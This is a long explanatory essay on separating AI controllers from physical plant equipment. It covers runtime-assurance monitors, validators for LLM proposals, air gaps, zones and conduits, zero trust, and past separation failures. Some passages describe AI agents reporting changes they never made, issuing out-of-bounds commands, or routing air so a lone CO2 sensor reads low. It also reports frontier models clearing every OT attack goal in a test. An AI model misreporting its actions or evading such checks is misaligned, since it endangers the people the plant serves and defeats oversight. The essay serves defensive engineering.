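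The calculation assumes the valve stays fully open until it shuts. A real valve lets less water through as it closes, so this assumption leaves the AI a few centimetres less of the tank to use. A more exact model would recover some of that space, but it requires more computing and more knowledge of the valve. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (October 2026) still treats this trade-off between the computing needed and excessive caution as the main problem in designing switching rules.

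Aviation has a standard for this architecture. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, is mainly for unmanned aircraft with functions, including AI, that have not been assured by the usual methods. In its terms, the tank's 100 cm limit is a "predefined bound", and crossing it means the whole arrangement has failed. The 88 cm mark is the trigger threshold. Designers have to account for every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery, and make sure that exactly one controller is in command at any time. They should also prevent rapid switching between controllers, which would happen if the AI aimed for 87.9 cm and kept losing and regaining control of the valve. ASTM advises against using a monitor to make up for a badly designed controller.

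The guarantee is limited. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), Sha's original design protects the plant only from faults in the advanced controller, and it fails if the baseline controller or the decision module doesn't run correctly. *Certified Control* (2021) likewise says that a monitor can be trusted only if it is isolated and its check is sufficient for safety. If the tank's monitor runs on the AI's computer, a crash can disable both the monitor and the AI.

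For some machines, no simple baseline controller is good enough. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to prove the baseline controller safe in advance, checks its commands while the system is running, and proves that the architecture stays safe. In one case study, neural networks guided groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. This approach widens the range of equipment that an AI could run, but engineers then have to trust a more complicated check.

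### Where AI already runs equipment this way

Google's data centres were the first well-known example. In 2016 software from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was recommending cooling settings to operators, and by August 2018 it controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different actions would affect energy use, and the software chose the best action that met a set of safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checked that action against its limits before carrying it out. The software also discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain, and operators could return to ordinary rules at any time. Energy savings grew from about 12% to around 30% over some months. In 2022 DeepMind reported savings of about 9% and 13% from live trials of a related system at two other sites.

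Yokogawa's trial in early 2022 involved hazards closer to those that safety instrumented systems guard against. For 35 days, a learning controller ran part of a distillation process at a Japanese chemical plant, where experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't handle the process. Yokogawa had first trained the learning controller on a simulator. During the trial, it kept liquid levels and product quality within requirements as the winter weather changed. The plant's owner adopted it permanently in 2023, before Yokogawa built AI control into CENTUM.

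Both cases show that an AI can do useful work inside limits. They are weak evidence that the limits would hold against a bad controller, because an AI that stays well inside them never tests them. If accidents happen at random, a 35-day trial without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 31 a year. Confidence that the rate is as low as one per 1,000 years has to come from testing the safety system itself.

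*Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System*, by Aaseng, Frank and colleagues, describes a NASA test of this division of labour in a mock-up of a space habitat. The multi-day test, run in the late 2010s, combined real power hardware and flight computers with simulated life support, and included 13 electrical loads in all. The scheduler was a constraint solver, which searches for a timetable that satisfies fixed rules, rather than a system trained on data. The test is therefore evidence about the architecture but not about AI controllers.

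Every five minutes, a separate power controller forecast the energy available over the next two hours. The scheduler then listed which loads should be on in each five-minute slot and the order in which to switch them off in an emergency. In the hardest of the eight scenarios, the habitat lost one of its two batteries five minutes into a 55-minute eclipse. The power controller dropped the three lowest-priority loads, but the rest would still have used about 1.20 kilowatt-hours, and the remaining battery could safely supply only 1.134. The scheduler cut consumption to about 1.10 by scheduling a 30-minute shutdown of a rack of experiments, the longest its freezer could go without power. In other scenarios, the habitat kept running on one of its three flight computers, and after a fault in one life-support machine, the scheduler shut down another that depended on it.

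Everything worked as intended, but the boundary between scheduler and power controller would not contain a bad AI. The power controller did not reject a schedule that exceeded its energy forecast. It would have reduced later allowances and perhaps dropped more loads, possibly until no energy was left, but NASA did not test that case. The scheduler also supplied the list that determined which loads were dropped first. In the battery scenario, the power controller dropped the oxygen generator's fan, a cabin air fan and the atmosphere monitor, which was reasonable because the test represented a habitat with nobody aboard. With six people inside, a faulty scheduler could use the same list to make a working power controller switch off their air. The power controller needs its own list, which the scheduler cannot edit.

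Aaseng and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only some of the possible faults. *HabSim-HMS*, a later paper by Krishnan, Zhang and colleagues on a simulated lunar habitat, warns that adding automation to a complex system after the fact raises the risk of accidents, and recommends designing fault management in from the start. The power controller's missing refusal is the kind of gap that is easier to fix during design than after it is discovered in orbit.

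### Language models that may only propose

Researchers who bring language models into process control have mostly adopted a strict form of the same idea. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) require that the model never have the authority to execute actions. When a fault occurs, software collects the relevant facts about the plant and the model proposes a recovery action in a fixed format. A separate validator accepts the action or rejects it with a reason. After a rejection the model tries again, and if it runs out of attempts, an engineered safety fallback takes over. Conventional controllers run the fast control loops throughout.

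The validator can be symbolic or simulation-based. A symbolic validator checks the proposal against a map of the plant, such as whether the named valve exists and whether the plant can move from its present state to the proposed one. These checks take almost no time but don't account for physics, so they would accept a temperature target that the cooling system is too weak to reach. A simulation-based validator copies the plant's current state into a computer model and simulates the action. It would catch the unreachable temperature, but each attempt takes longer, and the plant may not be able to wait.

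Models seem to do a good deal better when a checker tells them why it rejected a proposal. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) gave models 180 randomly generated maps of 4 to 25 operating states and asked for a permitted route from a fault back to normal operation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found one every time within five corrections. On a laboratory rig with two heaters, a model inside a similar loop held the average temperature about as well as a conventional controller, and its performance depended heavily on the corrections. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a simulated mixing unit and a simulated chemical reactor, where small models produced valid recoveries in the time available. These models are all old now, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do. Joo and Kim's live runs suggest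 that models still need a checker.

The rule about execution authority is weaker than it sounds, because the quality of the check matters more than which component formally sends the command. If the validator automatically forwards every command it accepts, the model controls what the plant does whenever the validator misses a problem. Much the same is true when a person approves each action.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark for examining the actions that models propose. It scores the action separately from the diagnosis, because a model can correctly recognise a loss of cooling and then recommend something that breaks a procedure or relies on a suspect flow meter. Each proposal has to pass five gates: a complete record, valid evidence, sufficient understanding of the hazard, permission to act, and acceptable physical consequences. A proposal that fails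 any gate gets no overall score, so an excellent explanation can't compensate for exceeding the model's authority. Holding, verifying and calling a human count as proper actions, and one distillation case requires calling a human. Operators could use the test, but its first release covers only two plants, both described by the same team, and reports no results for any model, so it doesn't yet show that models can pass.

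Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman showed in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (November 2026) that a checker often can't tell from the text of a command whether the command is safe. "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable while the light curtain, a row of beams that detects a person reaching in, is clear, but dangerous when something interrupts a beam. A checker that sees only the text receives the same input in both cases, so if it always gives the same answer to the same input, it must be wrong in one of them.

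The researchers tested this with 15 commands, each paired with two machine states that required opposite answers, and counted a pair only if a model got both right. Without the machine's state, none of four small open-weight models could reliably tell the cases apart, even when given the safety rules. One model refused everything and another allowed everything. Their ordinary accuracy differed by 32 percentage points only because the test contained more unsafe cases than safe ones. When the researchers supplied the state, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right. The scores may not apply to larger models, but the argument about missing information does, because a more capable model still can't recover a fact it was never given.

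In the habitat, the command "open door 3" is routine or fatal depending on the pressure behind the door. The pressure switch in the door's motor circuit would catch the fatal case, which a filter that checks the core's messages for dangerous wording would miss. Limits therefore belong close to the equipment, where the current readings are. A plain program that applied the rules to the readings got all 15 pairs right, although the researchers had used the same rules to define the correct answers.

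### Limits that nobody wrote down

Critics object that somebody has to know the limits in advance and measure them with accurate sensors. In the tank example, a correct limit can easily become wrong. If the AI gains control of a second pump and the level can now rise by 3 cm a second, takeover has to happen by 82 cm. The old threshold of 88 cm would allow a nominal level of almost 106 cm. A valve that corrosion has slowed from five seconds to eight also lowers the required threshold to 82 cm, even with only the original pump. The monitor would show no fault in either case. Hobbs and colleagues accept that the guarantees no longer hold when the real system departs significantly from the model.

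Some limits also depend on what the AI has just done. Suppose the habitat's air must stay below 2% carbon dioxide and restoring removal can take two hours. With the doors open, six people raise the concentration by about 0.15 percentage points an hour, so the guard has to act by the time it reaches 1.7%. If the core closes the doors while all six are in one compartment, the concentration there rises by about 0.75 points an hour, and the guard has to act by 0.5%. A fixed threshold of 1.7% would work on most days, but in that emergency the guard would act too late to keep the air below 2%. ASTM allows thresholds that change with conditions, but the guard then needs data on doors and people as well as gas, which makes it more complex.

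Designers can partly protect the guard from bad sensors. ASTM requires software that checks whether each reading is within range and consistent with known physics. In the tank, a 5 cm jump in one second can't be real if the pump can change the level by only 2 cm in that time. NASA's fault detector treated a sensor as unreliable if its reading hadn't changed for many cycles, because readings from real sensors normally jitter a little. Adding a second sensor that works on a different principle gives further protection.

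None of these checks would reveal that an accurate sensor is measuring the wrong thing. If the habitat's guard has only one carbon dioxide sensor, in the laboratory, the core could keep that reading low by sending most of the fresh air there while the crew sleep in stale air next door. It could do this without touching the safety system, and every reading would be accurate. Preventing this requires a sensor everywhere people can be, which is practical in five compartments, but comparable coverage is much harder in a hospital or a city's water network.

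Supporters can answer that the most serious physical dangers are few and well known. Engineers understood the lethal dangers of pressure, temperature, oxygen and carbon dioxide long before AI controlled them, and the safe limits don't change when the AI does. Full separation also requires foresight, because someone has to list the vital systems and all their connections. This answer is convincing for an AI that saves energy within a familiar operating range, provided that the guard enforcing the limits has its own sensors, power and settings.

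The case is less convincing for an AI meant to handle emergencies. Vyas and colleagues expect language models to help most when a recovery depends on plant knowledge that nobody has fully listed in advance. A validator's rules and simulations are also most likely to be incomplete in those situations. In the habitat, it would be reasonable to let the core schedule power and air on ordinary days, behind a guard that monitors every compartment, and to require a crew member's approval for any recovery plan that takes the equipment outside conditions the designers had tested.

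## The case for controlled connections

A permanent gap and an independent guard both depend on somebody knowing every path between the AI and the equipment. Supporters of controlled connections doubt that anyone running a large plant knows them all. They would assume that links exist, decide which ones the plant needs, restrict those as tightly as possible and monitor them. In the habitat, the core could then request a change to the oxygen supply, but only over one link, in one format, and subject to several checks.

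### The air gap as a myth

Eric Byres, whose employer sold industrial firewalls, argued in *The Air Gap* (2013) that plants can't do without information from outside. Consultants send corrected control logic, software companies send patches, and the laboratory sends new recipes. If a plant unplugs its network cable, engineers bring in the same files on USB sticks and laptops, which are harder to manage and can carry malware just as easily. Byres noted that Siemens had dropped air gaps from its security advice, and quoted a US official whose teams found an average of 11 direct connections between plant and business networks.

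Byres also thought that believing in air gaps was itself harmful. According to Automation World's *Unicorns & Air Gaps* (2013), he blamed the belief for letting vendors excuse flaws in their products and managers justify weak security policies. If nobody expects an intruder to reach a controller, it may have no password and keep no logs, so one forgotten link exposes everything behind it. In *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), CISA and four other US federal bodies advise buyers to avoid equipment that relies on air gaps or segmentation alone for its security.

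Byres's claim is narrower than the word "myth" suggests. In *SCADA Air Gaps*, he objected to the idea that a control system can be truly isolated, but not to firewalls or data diodes. He also allowed for exceptions, such as a home thermostat and perhaps a nuclear reactor. In Digital Bond's *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011), an employee of Waterfall, which makes one-way gateways, had already replied to an earlier version of his argument. He argued that the most sensitive control systems still have real air gaps, and that one-way links give other plants most of the benefit while still supplying the business with live data. Each man favoured the kind of product his company sold, though both could still be right.

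This debate was about human intruders and whole plants with offices attached. A few life-support machines in one small habitat are much closer to Byres's exceptions, but his point about files also applies to AI. If a tired astronaut types the core's schedule into the oxygen controller, the schedule passes through no range check and leaves no record of where it came from. The gap has then replaced a connection the crew could have checked with manual entry, which they can't check.

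### Zones, conduits and the network in between

Engineers who accept connections usually organise them into the zones and conduits described in IEC 62443, a series of international standards on the security of industrial control systems. *How to Define Zones and Conduits*, published by the industry alliance ISAGCA, defines a *zone* as a group of devices that share the same security requirements. A *conduit* is a group of communication channels that connects zones and has its own security requirements. Under the part of the series on system design, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), engineers assess the risk to each zone and conduit, set a target security level, and add protection until the remaining risk is tolerable.

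Before the detailed assessment, the standard separates control equipment from business computers. It also separates safety-related equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices that connect through outside networks. The habitat would therefore have separate zones for the core, the air equipment and the guard that monitors carbon dioxide. The crew's wireless tablets, the maintenance laptop and the radio link to the ground would each be kept apart from those zones.

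Security levels in the series run from 1, which covers casual or accidental violations, to 4, which covers skilled attackers with extensive resources. An AI controller is hard to place on this scale because its ordinary mistakes belong at level 1, but if someone takes it over, or it starts working around obstacles to its goal, it may have the skills associated with levels 3 and 4. An operator should probably choose the level by what the AI could do if it tried, and review that choice whenever it installs a new model, because an upgrade can make the AI more capable even if the network stays the same.

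A narrow conduit is useful only if no other conduit bypasses it. According to ISAGCA's guide, a single PLC can easily connect to ten or more conduits. If the oxygen controller has one carefully checked link to the core and also gets its time from a clock that the core sets, the crew have two conduits to protect.

Engineers usually put a small buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the office and the plant so that neither connects directly to the other. The plant copies its readings to a database in the buffer network, and office software queries the copy. In January 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, with ASD's ACSC and six other agencies, issued secure connectivity principles that build on this arrangement. One principle is that every connection should start from inside the plant, so that the plant's boundary never has to accept an incoming connection.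 If a vendor needs access, the vendor and the plant both connect to an intermediary in the buffer network, which relays the traffic.

This rule stops the core from opening a connection, but the core can still control what is in a file that the oxygen controller's network fetches. Something therefore has to check the file's contents as well.

The buffer network also solves a maintenance problem. Plant equipment often stays in service for decades, and some of it no longer gets security updates. Machines in the buffer network can be modern, and engineers can patch or replace them without stopping the plant. One of them is usually a *jump host*, a hardened computer that every remote user has to go through. An engineer on the ground who wanted to adjust the habitat's water pump would log in to the jump host with two proofs of identity and work from there while it recorded the session. Under the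 principles, operators would open such access only when someone needs it and close it afterwards.

The same agencies want a written business case before a plant builds any connection. It should explain why the plant needs the link, what could happen if somebody misused it, whether the plant would come to depend on it, and which senior person is accountable. The agencies describe their principles as goals, not minimum requirements, so a plant can fall well short of them without breaking a rule.

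### An AI with an account of its own

*Zero trust* is the practice of trusting no user or device just because of its place on the network. The system checks who is making each request and whether they may take that action at that moment, and designers assume that an intruder has already got in. This suits AI controllers rather well, because the operator deliberately puts the AI inside the plant, where defences that only face outwards don't restrict it.

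An AI therefore needs its own identity. In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners ask operators to log the AI under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. If the habitat's core worked through a crew member's account, nobody could tell afterwards which of them had changed the oxygen. The record should come from the equipment that carries out the command, not from the AI, because agents in Joo and Kim's trial reported changes they had never made.

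The AI's account should also have few rights. CISA's zero trust guide describes read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller, so the core could read every gas sensor but change only one value. The January principles are stricter and would give monitoring and analysis systems no direct control over equipment. An AI that forecasts the habitat's power needs and also acts on its forecasts would break that principle. The designers could comply by letting the core submit requests and having a separate, simpler device issue the commands.

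Tight permissions can be dangerous in an emergency, so CISA also calls for accounts that let people bypass the normal checks. Under the January principles, any use of such an account would set off the highest level of alarm. These accounts are for people, and if the core could use one, its other restrictions would do little to limit it.

### Watching the connections

In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (September 2026), Robert M. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, argues that operators should be able to see what is happening in their plants before they add AI. He writes that early adopters are already moving AI into the control loop, and that boards and investors are pressing for more. Many operators already can't work out what caused an incident, because nobody recorded what the equipment was doing. AI adds another layer of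 decisions for investigators to reconstruct.

Lee cites a finding from his company, Dragos, that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells this kind of monitoring. Companies that can afford it probably also have more security staff and better backups, so the monitoring may account for only part of the difference. The figures also apply only to ransomware, and five days would be much too slow if the habitat's carbon dioxide removers stopped. Monitoring can help a crew prevent later failures, but they need a faster way to respond to one in progress.

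CISA advises operators to send logs out of the plant network to storage that has no control path back in. In the habitat, a recorder that can only add entries would be better than the core, the obvious destination, because the core is the one machine that shouldn't be able to edit the logs. Preferably, there would also be a copy on the ground.

CISA's guide describes two ways to spot suspicious commands. Software can learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it, which works well in plants that do the same thing every day. Alternatively, engineers can specify which commands are valid in which conditions and flag everything else. Learned baselines are likely to work less well with an AI controller, because a good controller will keep finding new ways to run the plant and a model update may suddenly change its behavior. A written specification avoids this problem but takes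 work to write.

### What the agencies advise for AI

The December 2025 guidance is the fullest official statement of how to connect an AI to a plant. It is voluntary, and several companies that sell security products contributed to it. CISA and its partners first ask operators to consider whether an established tool would be enough. If AI is still the best choice, they prefer designs where the plant pushes data out to the AI, so the AI never has standing access to the plant's network.

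They also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. Their reasons are safety and timing, since an AI may respond too slowly for some equipment, and a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Where an AI changes the control logic directly, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring in a person at predetermined points. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. The advice to limit active control still leaves room for an AI like the habitat's core to control some things.

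Operators should decide in advance when the plant will fall back to automation without AI. The habitat's crew could compare the core's hourly forecast of battery charge with the actual charge, and switch to a fixed schedule if the forecast was off by more than 5% for three hours in a row. This threshold can catch a core that is getting worse while the air is still fine, whereas the carbon dioxide guard acts only near a physical limit. The fallback works only if somebody keeps the fixed schedule up to date and tests it.

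Some of the advice covers what to demand from vendors. Equipment now arrives with AI built in, and some of it needs an internet connection to work, so a plant that has kept AI out could acquire it with a replacement part. The agencies want operators to ask where the model runs, whether the product can work on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and under what conditions the operator can turn the AI features off. Vendors should also warn customers if they find that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action. Lee adds a commercial reason for these demands. He expects a downturn in the AI market at some point, and a plant that depends on a vendor's cloud could lose its AI overnight if the vendor fails.

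### A request for less oxygen

Suppose the habitat's battery is low, and the core sends a request to lower the oxygen set point from 21% to 20.5% for the next six hours so that the oxygen generator can run less. Half a percentage point of the habitat's 90 cubic metres is 0.45 cubic metres of oxygen. Six people use about 0.16 cubic metres an hour, so the generator could stay off for nearly three hours before the air reached the new set point. The saving is temporary, because the generator has to make up the difference later.

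The core leaves its request in the buffer network. A gateway, a small computer on the vital side, then runs the following checks on it. The limits are invented for the example, but most of the checks follow the agencies' advice.

| Check | What happens to this request | What the check would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The gateway opens a connection to the buffer network and finds the request | The core connecting to the oxygen controller by itself |
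| Identity | The digital signature matches the core's own account | Another program posing as the core |
| Format | The request has a set point, a value and a duration, and nothing else | Extra commands or an attached file |
| Permission | The core may ask to change the oxygen set point | A change to the low-oxygen alarm |
| Range and rate | 20.5% is between 20% and 22%, and the change is no more than half a point in a day | A cut to 18%, or several small cuts in a row |
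| Current conditions | All five compartments are near 21% and the doors are open | A cut while somebody is shut in a compartment |
| Approval | A crew member sees the sensor readings on the panel and accepts | A permitted change at a bad time, such as when someone is ill |
| Execution | The gateway writes the new value, reads it back and logs both | A false report from the core that the change went through |
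| Expiry | The set point returns to 21% after six hours | A temporary change that everyone forgets |

The format check is stricter than a scan for known threats. The January principles recommend a "known good" model, in which the gateway accepts only messages with the expected structure and values. If a field contains encoded data, the gateway should decode it and check what is inside. These checks are much easier with three short fields than with a paragraph of text, so any explanation the core produces for the crew should travel separately and never reach the gateway.

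The range check provides most of the protection. Even if the core were malicious and the crew approved everything it sent, this link would let it lower the oxygen only to 20%, over two days. US workplace rules class air as oxygen-deficient only below 19.5%, so nobody would be harmed. Without the range check, the crew's safety would depend on someone reading each request carefully, which is plausible for one request a day but not for thirty.

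The habitat can wait a few minutes for a person's approval because its oxygen level changes over hours. A machine that needs a new command every second can't wait, so the other checks have to be good enough without approval. The checks protect only this one link, not the generator's power supply or any other shared service.

### Rules that somebody can change

Critics of controlled connections point out that most of these checks are software, which an intruder or an update can change as easily as a software interlock. A typing mistake could change the lower limit from 20% to 10%. CISA concedes that people misconfigure network divisions and write rules that allow too much access, and it wants operators to keep testing both.

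In CI Fortify, ASD's ACSC is stricter, accepting virtual divisions of a shared switch only as an interim measure. It also warns about software-defined networking, in which a central program turns an operator's policy into settings for every device. An intruder may exploit this extra layer, and the agency doesn't consider the resulting separation equivalent to separate hardware.

An AI controller probably makes misconfigured rules more dangerous. A human intruder has to get in and then find the mistake, but an AI already sends commands all day and may come across it by accident. If the filter in Joo and Kim's trial had been missing the line that blocked the agents' out-of-bounds commands, those commands could have gone through within hours of the mistake.

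Designers can reduce the risk by carefully choosing who can edit the rules. ASD's ACSC recommends a separate management network for this, with its own connections and dedicated workstations. In the habitat, the crew would change the gateway's settings only from the vital side, and the oxygen controller would hold its own copy of the 20% limit, so that a mistake in the gateway alone couldn't override it. Letting the core manage the habitat's network would spare the crew tedious work that software does well, but it would also let the core write its own permissions.

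The best reply to the critics is that many services can't be fully separated. A grid operator has to coordinate wind farms and batteries hundreds of kilometres apart, and ASD's ACSC allows for such operators in CI Fortify. Under the January principles, some data may also have to keep flowing during a crisis, because losing it would be unsafe or have national consequences. Attackers also target these systems. Lee describes a December 2025 attack in Poland as the first major coordinated attack on distributed energy resources, which he says companies are deploying AI to optimise.

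Well-organised connections are also easier to disconnect. An operator who knows what each link does can cut off one compromised vendor instead of disconnecting everything, which may be the only option in a tangled network. CISA warns that sudden isolation can itself shut down production or cause a safety incident. It put its name to both the zero trust guide and CI Fortify, and the two are compatible if engineers build each connection expecting to have to remove it one day.

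The argument from distance is close to decisive for a national grid but weak in the habitat, where the core and the oxygen generator are a few metres apart and granting the core's request would save only a few hours of battery power. A crew who wanted that saving could still keep the link on ordinary days if it ran through a single cable they could pull out by hand.

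## Whether the separation holds in practice

Unplugging one cable isolates the habitat's core from the oxygen generator only if nothing else connects them. Operators of real plants have often been wrong about what was connected. In several documented cases, problems spread through a link the operators had forgotten, misunderstood or never known about, and reached equipment they considered protected.

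The known cases are a biased sample, because an operator whose air gap held has no incident to report. There seems to be no public count of how many plants claim to be separated, or of how many of those claims inspectors have checked. The cases are therefore better evidence of how separation fails than of how often it does. Most involve human attackers or ordinary software, and some are much more relevant to AI controllers than others.

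### Davis-Besse, Hatch and Natanz

On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. A firewall between the owner's office network and the internet blocked the traffic that Slammer used to spread, but a consultant's company had its own line into the office network that bypassed the firewall. The office network was connected to the plant network. The NRC told other plant owners in *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003) that the worm's traffic overloaded the plant network. Operators went 4 hours and 50 minutes without the display that summarises the reactor's safety readings, and 6 hours and 9 minutes without the plant's process computer.

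Nobody was in danger, since the reactor had been out of service for nearly a year and analogue instruments backed up both systems. Slammer reached the plant by chance, because it tried addresses at random and some of those attempts went through the consultant's line. An AI controller that tries whatever might serve its goal could find a forgotten link in much the same way.

An update to an office computer led to a 48-hour shutdown of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia in March 2008, with no malicious software involved, as Brian Krebs reported in the Washington Post's *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (2008). The computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's control systems, and its software kept the data on the two machines synchronised. When an engineer restarted the computer after the update, the restart also reset the data on the control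 system. The safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the fuel and shut the reactor down.

Staff at Hatch knew that data could travel both ways between the office and control networks, but the engineer didn't know that restarting one computer would reset the other. A network map that listed the link but not its effects would not have helped. Engineers later removed the network connections between the affected machines. A one-way link could have supplied the same data without the risk.

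Hatch is probably the closest precedent for an AI controller, because routine maintenance on one machine disrupted another. In the habitat, an update to the core might erase the daily schedule that the oxygen generator copies from it. A safety system that shuts down equipment when data goes missing, as Hatch's did, would then stop the generator and cut off the oxygen supply.

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz appears to have had a real air gap. Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, crossed it on a USB drive, according to *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes et al., 2026). The malware changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. In December 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that the plant might have lost about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran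 admitted to problems with a limited number.

Symantec, a security company, traced the known Stuxnet infections to five organisations inside Iran, so a contractor may have carried the infected drive into Natanz. The attack took extensive preparation, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Few attackers could match that effort, so Natanz doesn't show that an ordinary criminal can cross an air gap. An AI controller may not need that much effort if people routinely carry its files across the gap.

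### Eleven links on average

Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity centre, told a House subcommittee in May 2011 that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, his teams had never found an operations network that was separate from the company's business network. They found an average of 11 direct connections, the figure Byres quoted, and as many as 250 in extreme cases.

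McGurk gave the number of connections but didn't say how many the operators already knew about. A documented link through a well-maintained firewall and a forgotten cable each count as one connection. The companies may not have been typical, and the figures are now 15 years old.

The finding that none of the networks was separate is harder to dismiss. If 3% of such companies had kept the two networks apart, the chance of finding none in 200 assessments would have been about 0.2%. Full separation was therefore probably very rare in 2011 among the kind of companies the department assessed. This supports Byres's view of large industrial sites, but not of a small set of deliberately isolated machines, because the teams were comparing whole networks.

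### Water pumps on the public internet

The largest recent set of cases comes from American water utilities. From 27 July 2026, utilities in at least seven states reported attacks on their pump and valve controllers, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers locked operators out. Some utilities had flooding, and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. At least one found changed programs on its controllers at several sites. CISA reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

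The effect of losing a controller depended largely on what it did. The FBI and EPA note that some controllers only monitored equipment while others ran it, and that some utilities could switch to manual operation more easily than others. Losing a controller that only reported a tank's level left operators without a reading, but the pump kept working.

According to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026), CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers had targeted in July, commonly controllers wired directly to a cellular modem. Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026) adds that many had no firewall or gateway between them and the internet. The count is of systems, and one utility may own several, although SC Media's headline, *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*, treats them as utilities. Because the count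 includes only exposed systems, it can't be used to calculate what share of all the attacked systems were exposed.

In Minnesota, attackers hit more than 30 water systems, but by 29 July the state had not publicly identified how they got in, according to The Hacker News (2026). Most of the confirmed attacks involved technology for remotely monitoring and controlling equipment, the state's IT agency told Fortune (2026), and not every affected community lost water service. American University's *How hackers attack municipal water systems and why utilities are vulnerable* says early reports point to controllers that communicated directly over the internet. This is the most likely explanation, given what happened in other states.

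Some of the utilities probably believed these controllers were separate. CISA warned that even organisations with mature security should check their external connections, because operators, vendors or installers may have fitted undocumented modems. The FBI and EPA found that several victims had similar network set-ups provided by outside companies, so one firm's design could expose many customers. Other utilities must have known about their modems, since a modem is a cheap way to check on a pump that is miles from the office. No agency has said how many victims were in each group.

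Public warnings had not been enough to close these links. The FBI, CISA and five other US bodies had published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), about attacks on internet-connected controllers, in April, almost 16 weeks before the July attacks. In August, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), from the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, described attackers using AI to write tools for another make of controller, apparently to prepare for later attacks. The agencies again warned that owners who rely on outside contractors may not realise their equipment is exposed.

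A modem can undermine separation from an AI even if no attacker is involved. Suppose a utility keeps its office and plant networks apart and runs a language-model agent with internet access in the office. If a pump's controller has a modem, the agent and the pump are both on the internet, so there is a path between them that appears on neither network's diagram. The habitat could have the same problem if the core communicates with the ground by radio and a vendor has fitted the oxygen generator with its own radio for maintenance. The two links would connect on the ground, even though each looks harmless from inside the habitat.

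### Two power plants, one explanation

In July 2026 an attack shut down a small gas-turbine plant in Britain for four days. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) reports that the government confirmed an incident affecting a small-scale generator and said the wider energy system was never at risk. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026) notes that almost all other public information comes from a single Telegraph report, and the attack's link to Iran is unconfirmed.

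Nobody outside the investigation knows whether the plant was reachable from the internet. SecurityBuzz's *UK Power Plant Cyberattack Comes Amid Wider OT Security Warnings* says that neither how the attackers got in nor which systems they reached is public. The four-day shutdown is also hard to interpret, because TrendAI's *UK Power Facility Cyberattack Shutdown* notes that a small plant the grid could do without may have stayed off while its staff checked that it was safe to restart. The case shows that attackers can stop a generator, but it is not evidence for or against any kind of separation.

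Poland published much more about an attack on a heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 people. On the morning of 29 December 2025, the same day as the wider attack on Polish energy sites that Lee described, attackers reached the plant's control systems and a steam turbine shut down. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* took more than three months to complete. The investigators knew of no earlier incident in which attackers had got in the same way. TrendAI says that CERT Polska traced an attack on a heat and power plant, apparently this one, to a misconfiguration. Other operators can check their own plants for the same mistake, which the owners of small British generators still can't do.

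### Sixteen minutes across a segmented plant

In October 2026, the US consulting firm Booz Allen ran a laboratory test of what frontier AI models can do once they are inside a connected network. It built a mock manufacturing plant in Chantilly, Virginia, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, real controllers and a robotic arm, and divided the network into layered zones like those of a working factory. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the firm told the models how the network's address ranges were divided but gave them no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight of the firm's attack objectives. The fastest run that Pogorelec describes took little more than 16 minutes from the first break-in at the network's outer edge to activity among the controllers.

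The test covered a segmented network in which every zone was connected to another through some device. Firewalls and other rules slowed the models or raised alerts but didn't stop them. An air gap would have posed a different problem, so the 16 minutes don't indicate how long one would last. The result applies most directly to the controlled connections that CISA and its partners recommend. Monitoring that takes days to expose an intruder is far too slow for a model that needs a quarter of an hour.

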